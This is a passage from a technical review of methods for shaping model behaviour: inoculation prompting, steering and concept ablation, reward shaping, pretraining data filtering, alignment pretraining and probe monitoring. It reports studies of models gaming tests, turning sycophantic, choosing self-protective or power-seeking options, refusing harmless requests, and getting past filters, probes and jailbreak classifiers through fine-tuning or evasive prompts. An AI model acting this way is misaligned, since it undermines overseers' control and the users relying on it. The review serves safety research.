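Suppose 90% of the training answers are malicious, and the original model is malicious 1% of the time. Ordinary training has to raise the odds of a malicious answer from 1:99 to 9:1, a factor of 891. If the prompt already makes the model malicious 75% of the time, the odds start at 3:1 and training only has to triple them. Without the prompt, tripling the original odds gives 3:99, or about 3% malicious answers.

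Tan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, solutions that game their tests, and the unpopular aesthetic preferences that Gupta and colleagues also used. Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced broad misalignment on all three, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention them had no protective effect.

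The calculation also predicts that prompts which elicit a behaviour more strongly should protect against it better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between elicitation and protection in four cases. A fifth case fits the prediction less well. They trained a Qwen 2 base model only on programming solutions that pass the visible test but fail on other inputs. None of their prompts had made the original model write such solutions, but training with the prompts still reduced the cheating. With two of the four prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than the original.

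One possible reason is that a prompt can make the training answers more likely without making them likely enough to appear in samples. Another is that the base model learned to follow instructions early in training, after which the prompt began to work. The method is also sensitive to wording. In an experiment on sycophancy, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made it much less effective.

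A more serious problem is that the model still learns to misbehave when the prompt is present, and similar prompts may also trigger the behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including a harmless one. Tan and colleagues saw the same with "You write insecure code", a prompt they hadn't used in training.

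*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the problem in a variant that uses an invented token in place of an ordinary instruction. Without a cue, the model's misalignment rate was 0.21 on prompts similar to the training data. Mentioning quarantine in the system prompt raised it to 0.51, and mentioning a simulation raised it to 0.43. An evaluation with only the default prompt would therefore underestimate how much bad behaviour the model had learned.

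### Steering and ablation during training

Steering during training works the same way, but with a vector instead of the prompt. The developer adds the unwanted concept's direction to the activations while the model trains, then stops adding it when the model is in use. If the vector already makes the training answers more likely, training has to change the weights less. For example, adding the toxic-persona direction to GPT-4o lowered the loss on the incorrect-advice datasets, which means it made the bad advice more likely. Subtracting a concept's direction makes the training answers less likely, so training has to move the weights further toward the concept, which is useful when the concept is desirable.

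Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the direction instead of adding it. At the chosen layer, the model trains with

$$h' = Ph, \qquad P = I - \hat v \hat v^\top.$$

If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h'$, the gradient with respect to $h$ is $Pg$, and

$$\hat v^\top P g = 0.$$

Training therefore does not push directly along the direction $\hat v$ at that layer. If the push would have been $(3, 4)$ and $\hat v = (1, 0)$, only $(0, 4)$ remains.

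Ablating a concept during training doesn't guarantee that it stays unchanged afterwards. The remaining push can still strengthen the direction on other prompts through the kernel $M$. The model may also learn the behaviour through other features, as seems to have happened when Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised selected SAE components. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish ablation from their own method, which changes how much a concept contributes to the reward.

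### Filtering and reward shaping in preference training

In preference training, reward shaping adds an offset $o$ to the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \Delta_\theta + o\big),$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the ordinary loss. The offset is positive if the unwanted concept already accounts for part of the preference. The gradient of this loss is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta - o)$. At the start of training, $\Delta_\theta = 0$, so an ordinary pair has a weight of 0.5. An offset of 2 reduces the weight to 0.12, and an offset of −2 raises it to 0.88.

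Filtering out a pair reduces its weight to 0, which can stop the model from learning something but can't make it learn more from the remaining pairs. Reward shaping can do both, and its effect varies gradually with the classifier's score. It can also give less weight to a pair that shows an unwanted concept, so the model can still learn something useful from it. Goodfire's experiment on OLMo 2 used a cruder method to reverse a lesson, swapping the accepted and rejected answers.

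### Planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the four methods on traits they had planted in Llama 3.1 8B: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict, and a habit of working goblins into explanations. To plant them, they rewrote about 5% of the answers in the fine-tuning data and created new preference pairs for about 5% of the prompts in Dolci. In each new pair, the accepted answer showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. In the goblin experiment, half of the answers on a set of benchmark tasks mentioned goblins.

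The researchers left the poisoned fine-tuning in place and intervened only during preference training. All four methods substantially reduced the traits overall, but token filtering was less reliable than the others. It removes individual words from training when a classifier associates them with the trait. This suits a habit that depends on the word "goblin", but formality or overconfidence is spread over a whole answer, so the model can still learn it from the remaining words.

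These conditions were favourable because the researchers knew what they had planted, and their directions distinguished answers with and without each trait with F1 scores of 0.96 to 1.00 (1 is perfect). They left out filtering whole examples because it would have simply removed the planted data.

### Formatting in real preference data

The next test used the unpoisoned Dolci data, which makes models use more bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and long dashes. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent the increase in one kind of formatting at a time, and searched the answers to count all five kinds. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best overall, with little loss of accuracy on other tasks.

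Most versions also reduced formatting they didn't target, as expected if the concepts aren't independent. For example, a linear probe for bold text acted more like a probe for general style. SAE features were more specific but removed less of the targeted formatting, possibly because each feature covers only some uses of a format.

These results are compatible with Rosser and Lee's failure to reduce bold text by deleting its markup, because Bhalla and colleagues' filter only had to prevent the increase in bold text from preference training, not eliminate bold text entirely.

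### Restoring refusals

To counter the loss of refusals during preference training, Bhalla and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model from its activations on harmful and harmless requests, then used it for filtering, steering and reward shaping. In each cell below, the first figure is the average rate of harmful responses and the second is the share of harmless requests that the model answered:

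| Model | Before preference training | Ordinary preference training | Filtering 5% of pairs | Steering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7%, 88.8% | 21.7%, 98.8% | 15.6%, 96.0% | 5.9%, 82.0% | 4.0%, 84.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0%, 89.6% | 13.2%, 98.0% | 5.8%, 93.2% | 9.4%, 91.6% | 1.4%, 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0%, 90.0% | 14.3%, 100% | 5.1%, 97.6% | 11.6%, 99.6% | 3.4%, 96.4% |
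| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4%, 88.4% | 19.7%, 97.6% | 5.0%, 94.0% | 17.9%, 98.4% | 0.3%, 85.6% |

Reward shaping gave the fewest harmful responses in every model, but it usually also made the model refuse noticeably more harmless requests. Filtering had a smaller effect on both. For the two smaller models, the table shows the best of several settings for each method, and more settings were tried for steering than for the other two methods. The 32-billion-parameter model gives a fairer comparison because each method had just one setting. In that model, reward shaping was only slightly better than filtering on harmful requests and slightly worse on harmless ones.

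Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers dropped it from this experiment. They also steered the model away from refusal while it processed accepted answers, so that the weights would have to learn a stronger tendency to refuse. As an unexpected side effect, the refusal direction influenced the model's behaviour less after training, even when they recomputed it from the trained model. They suggest that the changes made in training bypassed the intervention.

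They then steered on the rejected answers instead, so that the vector would account for the preference against refusing. This worked better. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it reduced harmful responses to 8.8%, while the model answered 98.8% of harmless requests. A developer who hopes to steer a model later therefore has to check that the training method hasn't weakened the direction.

### Narrow behaviours

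The methods were much less successful on four narrow behaviours found in Dolci: naming the benchmark a question describes, writing crude fan fiction, inventing web links in answers on sensitive topics, and praising users who ask about physics.

| Behaviour and measure | Before preference training | Ordinary preference training | Best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark recognition, share correct | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.23, reward shaping |
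| Crude fan fiction, average content score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83, keyword filter |
| Invented links, total | 37 | 412 | 354, link filter |
| Praise in physics answers, average score | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80, reward shaping |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. It came from filtering out 9,732 preference pairs with links in the accepted answer, which prevented only about 15% of the increase. For benchmark recognition and fan fiction, removing the group of prompts most closely tied to each behaviour left it slightly more common than after ordinary training.

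Bhalla and colleagues attribute these failures to correlated concepts. Other data can reward more elaborate answers or more praise in general, which may also increase the narrow behaviour. They also found a much larger group of similar fan-fiction examples in the fine-tuning data, so the model had trained on this kind of story before preference training began. Other preference pairs could then strengthen the tendency even after the filter removed the obvious pairs.

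## Filtering the data or controlling the model at run time

Filtering had little effect on crude fan fiction or benchmark recognition, partly because other data strengthened the same tendencies. When filtering doesn't work well, a developer can steer or monitor the model while it runs, without changing its weights.

The argument for filtering has three premises: certain examples raised the behaviour, the model wouldn't show it without them, and removing them costs little else. The argument for runtime control also has three: a direction moves the behaviour, the model's own behaviour runs through that direction, and changing it disturbs little else. Each premise seems to fail in at least one known case:

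| Premise | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| These examples raised the behaviour | An influence function traced Qwen's advice on revenge largely to texts about legal terms, tax relief and food |
| Without them, the behaviour would be absent | Olmo 3 still presented both sides of a question after Rosser and Lee removed the examples that seemed responsible |
| Removing them costs little else | Removing toxic text from pretraining data can make toxicity harder to control later |
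| The direction moves the behaviour | The direction for settled gains and losses barely changed Gemma's wagers |
| The model's own behaviour runs through it | Ablating as many as five directions did not stop Llama from refusing harmless requests |
| Changing it disturbs little else | The same ablation made a small Qwen model's text incoherent |

Strong enough steering can sometimes suppress a behaviour even if the behaviour doesn't depend on the steered direction, but stronger steering also disturbs more of the model's other behaviour. Filtering, however, can't prevent a behaviour that the remaining data would produce, so the developer has to rewrite or add data instead.

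Both arguments can also be sound. Removing risky financial advice from the training data eliminated emergent misalignment in Olmo 3, and subtracting a single persona feature removed most of it in Gemma 3. The choice then depends on the drawbacks of each method and on who controls the weights.

### Toxic data and easier steering

Developers often remove toxic text before pretraining. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this filtering makes a model's toxicity harder to reduce afterwards.

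A model with more features than dimensions has to represent some of them along overlapping directions. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i^\top v_j|.$$

Pushing the activation a distance $\alpha$ along $v_i$ also moves it by up to $\alpha\,\mathcal{E}_i$ along another feature's direction, where $\mathcal{E}_i$ is the feature's entanglement. A developer who can tolerate a side effect of 0.4 can therefore push by 0.5 if the entanglement is 0.8, or by 1 if it is 0.4. In tiny transformers with 12 features and four dimensions, features rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and more data reduced the difference.

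The researchers then pretrained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on a fixed amount of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the data, with two training runs for each mixture. After training, they steered 30 attention heads away from toxicity and scored the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of two benchmarks. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means that the model predicts ordinary text less well:

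| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

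Training on toxic data made the model more toxic without steering but less toxic with steering. On Toxigen, the steered model was least toxic with 10% toxic data. With more, its toxicity rose but stayed below the clean model's.

Comparing the models at the same nominal steering strength exaggerates the benefit, because strong steering did more damage to the model trained on toxic data. It is fairer to compare rows with similar losses, such as medium steering of that model (2.85) and strong steering of the clean one (2.88). In that comparison, the model trained on toxic data scores much better on Toxigen (8.19 against 19.82) but no better on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33).

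Preference training gives better evidence of a benefit from toxic data on the second benchmark, Real Toxicity Prompts, where lower scores are better. DPO scored 13.02 with 10% toxic data and 29.67 with clean data, at almost the same loss. Supervised fine-tuning benefited only slightly.

It is less certain that reduced entanglement explains these results, because Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the tiny transformers. In the OLMo models they trained a probe on each attention head, and average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher with 25% toxic data than with none. More heads also had unusually accurate probes, which could help steering because the method relies on those heads. This shows that toxicity became easier to detect, but not that its direction overlapped less with other directions.

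Whether to filter toxic text therefore depends partly on whether the developer will control the model at run time. A developer who runs the model and steers every answer might do better to keep some toxic text in the training data. If the weights are released, filtering might be better, because anyone can switch off the steering and use the more toxic unsteered model.

### What pretraining filters prevent

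The strongest evidence for filtering concerns dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two blocklisted terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a classifier to review flagged documents in the last stage of training, and took less than 1% of the training compute to run. The filtered models scored at chance on the harder of two tests of biothreat knowledge, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

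Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they did well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, prevented models from using such passages. However, fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge. Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack than either alone, but no model resisted an attack that combined harmful fine-tuning with a supplied passage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a model with online search can acquire capabilities that its training data left out.

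Filtering seems less dependable for tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply, than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, and that tendencies don't require such knowledge. If so, it is more likely for knowledge than for tendencies that the behaviour would be absent without the filtered examples.

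Filtering knowledge out of the training data doesn't necessarily make a model harder to control. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from pretraining data, either as whole documents or as individual tokens. They then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions.

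Rathi and Radford explain why toxicity might be different. A model that has never trained on medical terms can recognise a medical question because the words are unfamiliar. Toxic remarks use words that also appear in harmless text, so the model needs examples to learn the difference. Consistent with this, probes on the filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as before, but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train a filtered model to refuse medical questions in general, but might not be able to limit refusals to one branch of medicine.

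### Adding good examples

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered data to change a tendency. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of text about artificial intelligence, then gave them scenarios with two options. The misaligned option would help a system protect itself or gain power, for example by making its successor loyal to its own values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option. The last column shows results for models that all had the same further training and a system prompt asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

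| Pretraining data | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 9% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 21% |

Filtering helped, but adding documents about good behaviour helped much more, although they made up only about 1% of the data. The effect extended to scenarios with no matching documents, where the rate of misaligned actions before further training was 40% with unfiltered data, 22% after filtering and 6% with the added documents. The added documents may have helped more because many of them describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, while the filtered model saw few examples of any behaviour in such situations.

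In the last row, as in the toxicity result, bad examples made the base model worse but the finished model better than the unfiltered baseline. But when Tice and colleagues added the same kind of documents only during the last tenth of base-model training, the finished model chose the misaligned option 42% of the time. Each condition had one training run, so it is too early to recommend adding bad examples. Tice and colleagues also report that adding good examples did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

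### How long a filter lasts

Filtering the training data still has an effect after the weights are released, because nobody can simply switch it off. But people can still teach the model what the filter removed. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

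This is impressive compared with other safeguards, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute for such a fine-tuning run would cost less than \$100 if the attacker already had suitable data. Obtaining the data may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the benchmark they used and its datasets cost over \$200,000 to create.

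Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Filtering affected larger models more, and reversing it in those models took more compute. But fine-tuning the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, on the missing protein families restored its performance for about \$80 or less.

Developers may be able to make filtering more durable by also training the model to do worse on the removed data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents from pretraining data and used one training step in every 50 to increase the model's loss on some of the removed documents. At 1 billion parameters, a model trained with filtering alone needed about 0.1 million tokens of PubMed articles to match the unfiltered model's loss on such articles. With the added steps, it needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many.

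Two million tokens is still very little text, and these figures aren't directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. A model might reach a low loss on medical articles partly by learning their style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions. When tested on medical questions, the suppressed models in *DETER* lost their advantage over token filtering by the end of the longest fine-tuning runs.

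### Steering vectors from a model's own training data

If training data shaped a behaviour, those data might also produce a better vector for controlling it. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested this on refusals by Tülu 3 8B, a model whose fine-tuning data are public. They computed each vector as a difference of means between 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers from one dataset. They then steered the model at a range of strengths and counted a prompt as a success if any strength produced the opposite response in coherent text. A score of 1 means this worked for every prompt, in both directions.

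On Tülu, vectors from the three safety datasets in its own training mixture averaged 0.957, compared with 0.891 for vectors from four other datasets. The same two groups averaged 0.911 and 0.821 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which isn't known to have trained on any of these datasets. The advantage was therefore larger in the model where it should have been absent if the idea were right.

The most direct comparison also showed no benefit from training on the examples. Tülu's developers had trained on part of the CoCoNot dataset and left out the rest, and vectors from the two parts scored 0.924 and 0.928. Most of the overall advantage of the mixture's datasets on Tülu was due to one outside dataset's low score of 0.730. Without it, the outside average would be 0.945. The datasets in Tülu's mixture seem to be good sources of refusal vectors for either model.

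Bodin and colleagues also tried to guess which examples a model had trained on, for cases where the developer keeps the data secret. On Tülu, vectors from the most likely training examples scored only 0.009 to 0.014 higher than vectors from random ones. On Llama, they scored 0.058 to 0.454 lower. A developer therefore doesn't need to know where a behaviour came from to steer it, and knowing may not improve the vector. Because the steering strength could vary by prompt, the scores overstate what one fixed strength would achieve.

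### Monitoring with probes

A developer can also use a direction to monitor the model. A probe reads the activations during each answer and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. The system can then block the answer, send it to a check that uses more compute, or start steering.

Monitoring requires less of the direction than steering does. The probe has to detect the behaviour reliably, but the model doesn't have to use the information the probe reads.

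High accuracy may still not be enough when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe detects 95% of harmful answers but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million answers, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 9,999, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Such a probe could select answers for a second check, but blocking everything it flags would mostly block harmless answers.

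Monitoring can reduce the side effects of steering. Strong steering increased the clean OLMo model's loss by 0.28. If a probe flagged 1% of text, and the system steered only that text with the same increase in loss, the average increase would be about 0.003. However, steering could not help with harmful answers that the probe missed.

Probes may need retraining after each round of fine-tuning, and people who want harmful answers will look for prompts that avoid detection. Rathi and Radford note that easily found jailbreaks still defeat classifiers that monitor a model's inputs, outputs or activations. A good score on ordinary test prompts is therefore weak evidence that a probe will detect deliberate attempts to evade it.

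### Costs and access

The options differ as follows:

| | Filtering pretraining data | Changing fine-tuning data | Steering | Monitoring with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A new pretraining run | A new fine-tuning run | Computing and testing a vector | Training a probe and handling its alarms |
| Speed | Days to months | Usually hours to days | Immediate once the vector is ready | Immediate once the probe is ready |
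| Reversing it | Restore an older model or train again | Restore an older model or train again | Stop adding the vector | Switch off the probe |
| Likely side effects | Loss of related knowledge | Loss of other lessons in the same examples | Less coherent text, or changes in unrelated answers | False alarms |
| Access needed | Pretraining data and the whole training process | Fine-tuning data and the weights | Activations, with permission to change them | Activations |
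| If others can modify the weights | Lasts until they train on the missing material | Further fine-tuning may undo it | They can leave it out | They can leave it out |

Pretraining is expensive even for small models. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU hours, or roughly \$35,000, to train from start to finish. By contrast, Ostermann and colleagues rate steering with a difference of means as efficient in compute and data, and easy to reverse. They consider the evidence on how well several steering vectors combine to be mixed or incomplete.

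A filter's side effects are usually largest in neighbouring subjects. In the largest models that Glarou and Jaggi trained, removing medical documents increased the loss on correct answers to biology questions by 0.44, compared with 0.03 for general questions. Removing individual tokens can be more precise. Rathi and Radford found that, for the same reduction in medical ability, it preserved more biology ability than removing whole documents.

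A developer can release a steered model by adding a constant steering vector to its biases, so that the steering works without special software. This is more convenient but not much more secure, because a recipient can subtract the vector or fine-tune the model.

### The order of tests

It makes sense to begin with the tests that need the least training:

1. Decide who will control the weights. If the developer plans to release them, steering and monitoring can't be the main safeguards.
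2. Steer the finished model in both directions, ablate the direction, and compare each result with that for a random direction. Measure coherence and unrelated abilities at the same time.
3. Find out whether the training stage taught the behaviour or only elicited it, for example with prefills or by training the earlier model on an unrelated domain.
4. If the data might be responsible, remove the suspected examples and train again, preferably several times. Compare the result with removing the same number of random examples.
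5. If both approaches work, compare them at settings that cause similar side effects.

The order can change when the behaviour is dangerous. A developer who already runs such a model should start monitoring it immediately, and can also steer it if the vector passes the second test. The developer can do both before knowing where the behaviour came from.

### A taught behaviour with an identifiable source

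Suppose a developer finds that a model can answer detailed questions about making viruses more dangerous, and plans to release the next version's weights. The current model's pretraining data include technical papers on these methods. An earlier checkpoint can't give the answers, even when the developer writes the first few words of them.

Steering might suppress the answers, but recipients could run the model without it, so the developer needs to change the data. A first experiment could train two small models, one with the papers and one without. Both should train on the same amount of text, with other biology papers replacing the ones removed, so that a difference between the models isn't just due to less training or less science. Filtering has tended to be more effective in larger models, so a moderate effect in this experiment would be encouraging.

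If the small model trained without the papers does much worse on the dangerous questions and about as well on ordinary biology, the developer has good reason to filter the full dataset. Suppression during pretraining might make the filter's effect last longer. But the released model could still use dangerous text supplied in a prompt, and someone who has the missing papers could train it on them. If either would be unacceptable, filtering isn't enough to justify releasing the weights.

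Both kinds of measure are useful for a version of the model that the developer runs. Filtering reduces what the model learns in training, while a probe can detect dangerous material that enters through search results.

When a behaviour comes from preference training, as OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests did, the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only the preference training, without the suspected pairs. This experiment is much less expensive than repeating pretraining.

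### An elicited behaviour without an identifiable source

Suppose a company's assistant presents both sides even when a factual question has a settled answer, a habit similar to the one that filtering failed to remove from Olmo 3. If the company also finds in its own tests that training on code alone produces the habit, and that removing the top-ranked examples works no better than removing random ones, further filtering is unlikely to be worth doing.

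Steering is a better first choice than filtering. The company could compute a direction from pairs of answers to settled questions, one direct and one presenting both sides. If adding and ablating the direction both change the habit with few side effects, the company could use the vector right away. It would still want the assistant to present both sides of contested questions. Unlike filtering, steering can be switched on and off for each question, so the company could use a probe to distinguish settled questions from contested ones and steer only on the settled ones.

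If steering fails, or the company wants to release the weights, it can add data that demonstrate the desired behaviour without finding what caused the old one. This doesn't require repeating pretraining. Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. After the usual further training, and without a system prompt, the model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the baseline and 13.2% for a model trained with the documents throughout pretraining. Average performance on capability tests fell by about two percentage points.

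The company might still want to steer the retrained model to remove what is left of the habit. It would have to compute and test the vector again first.
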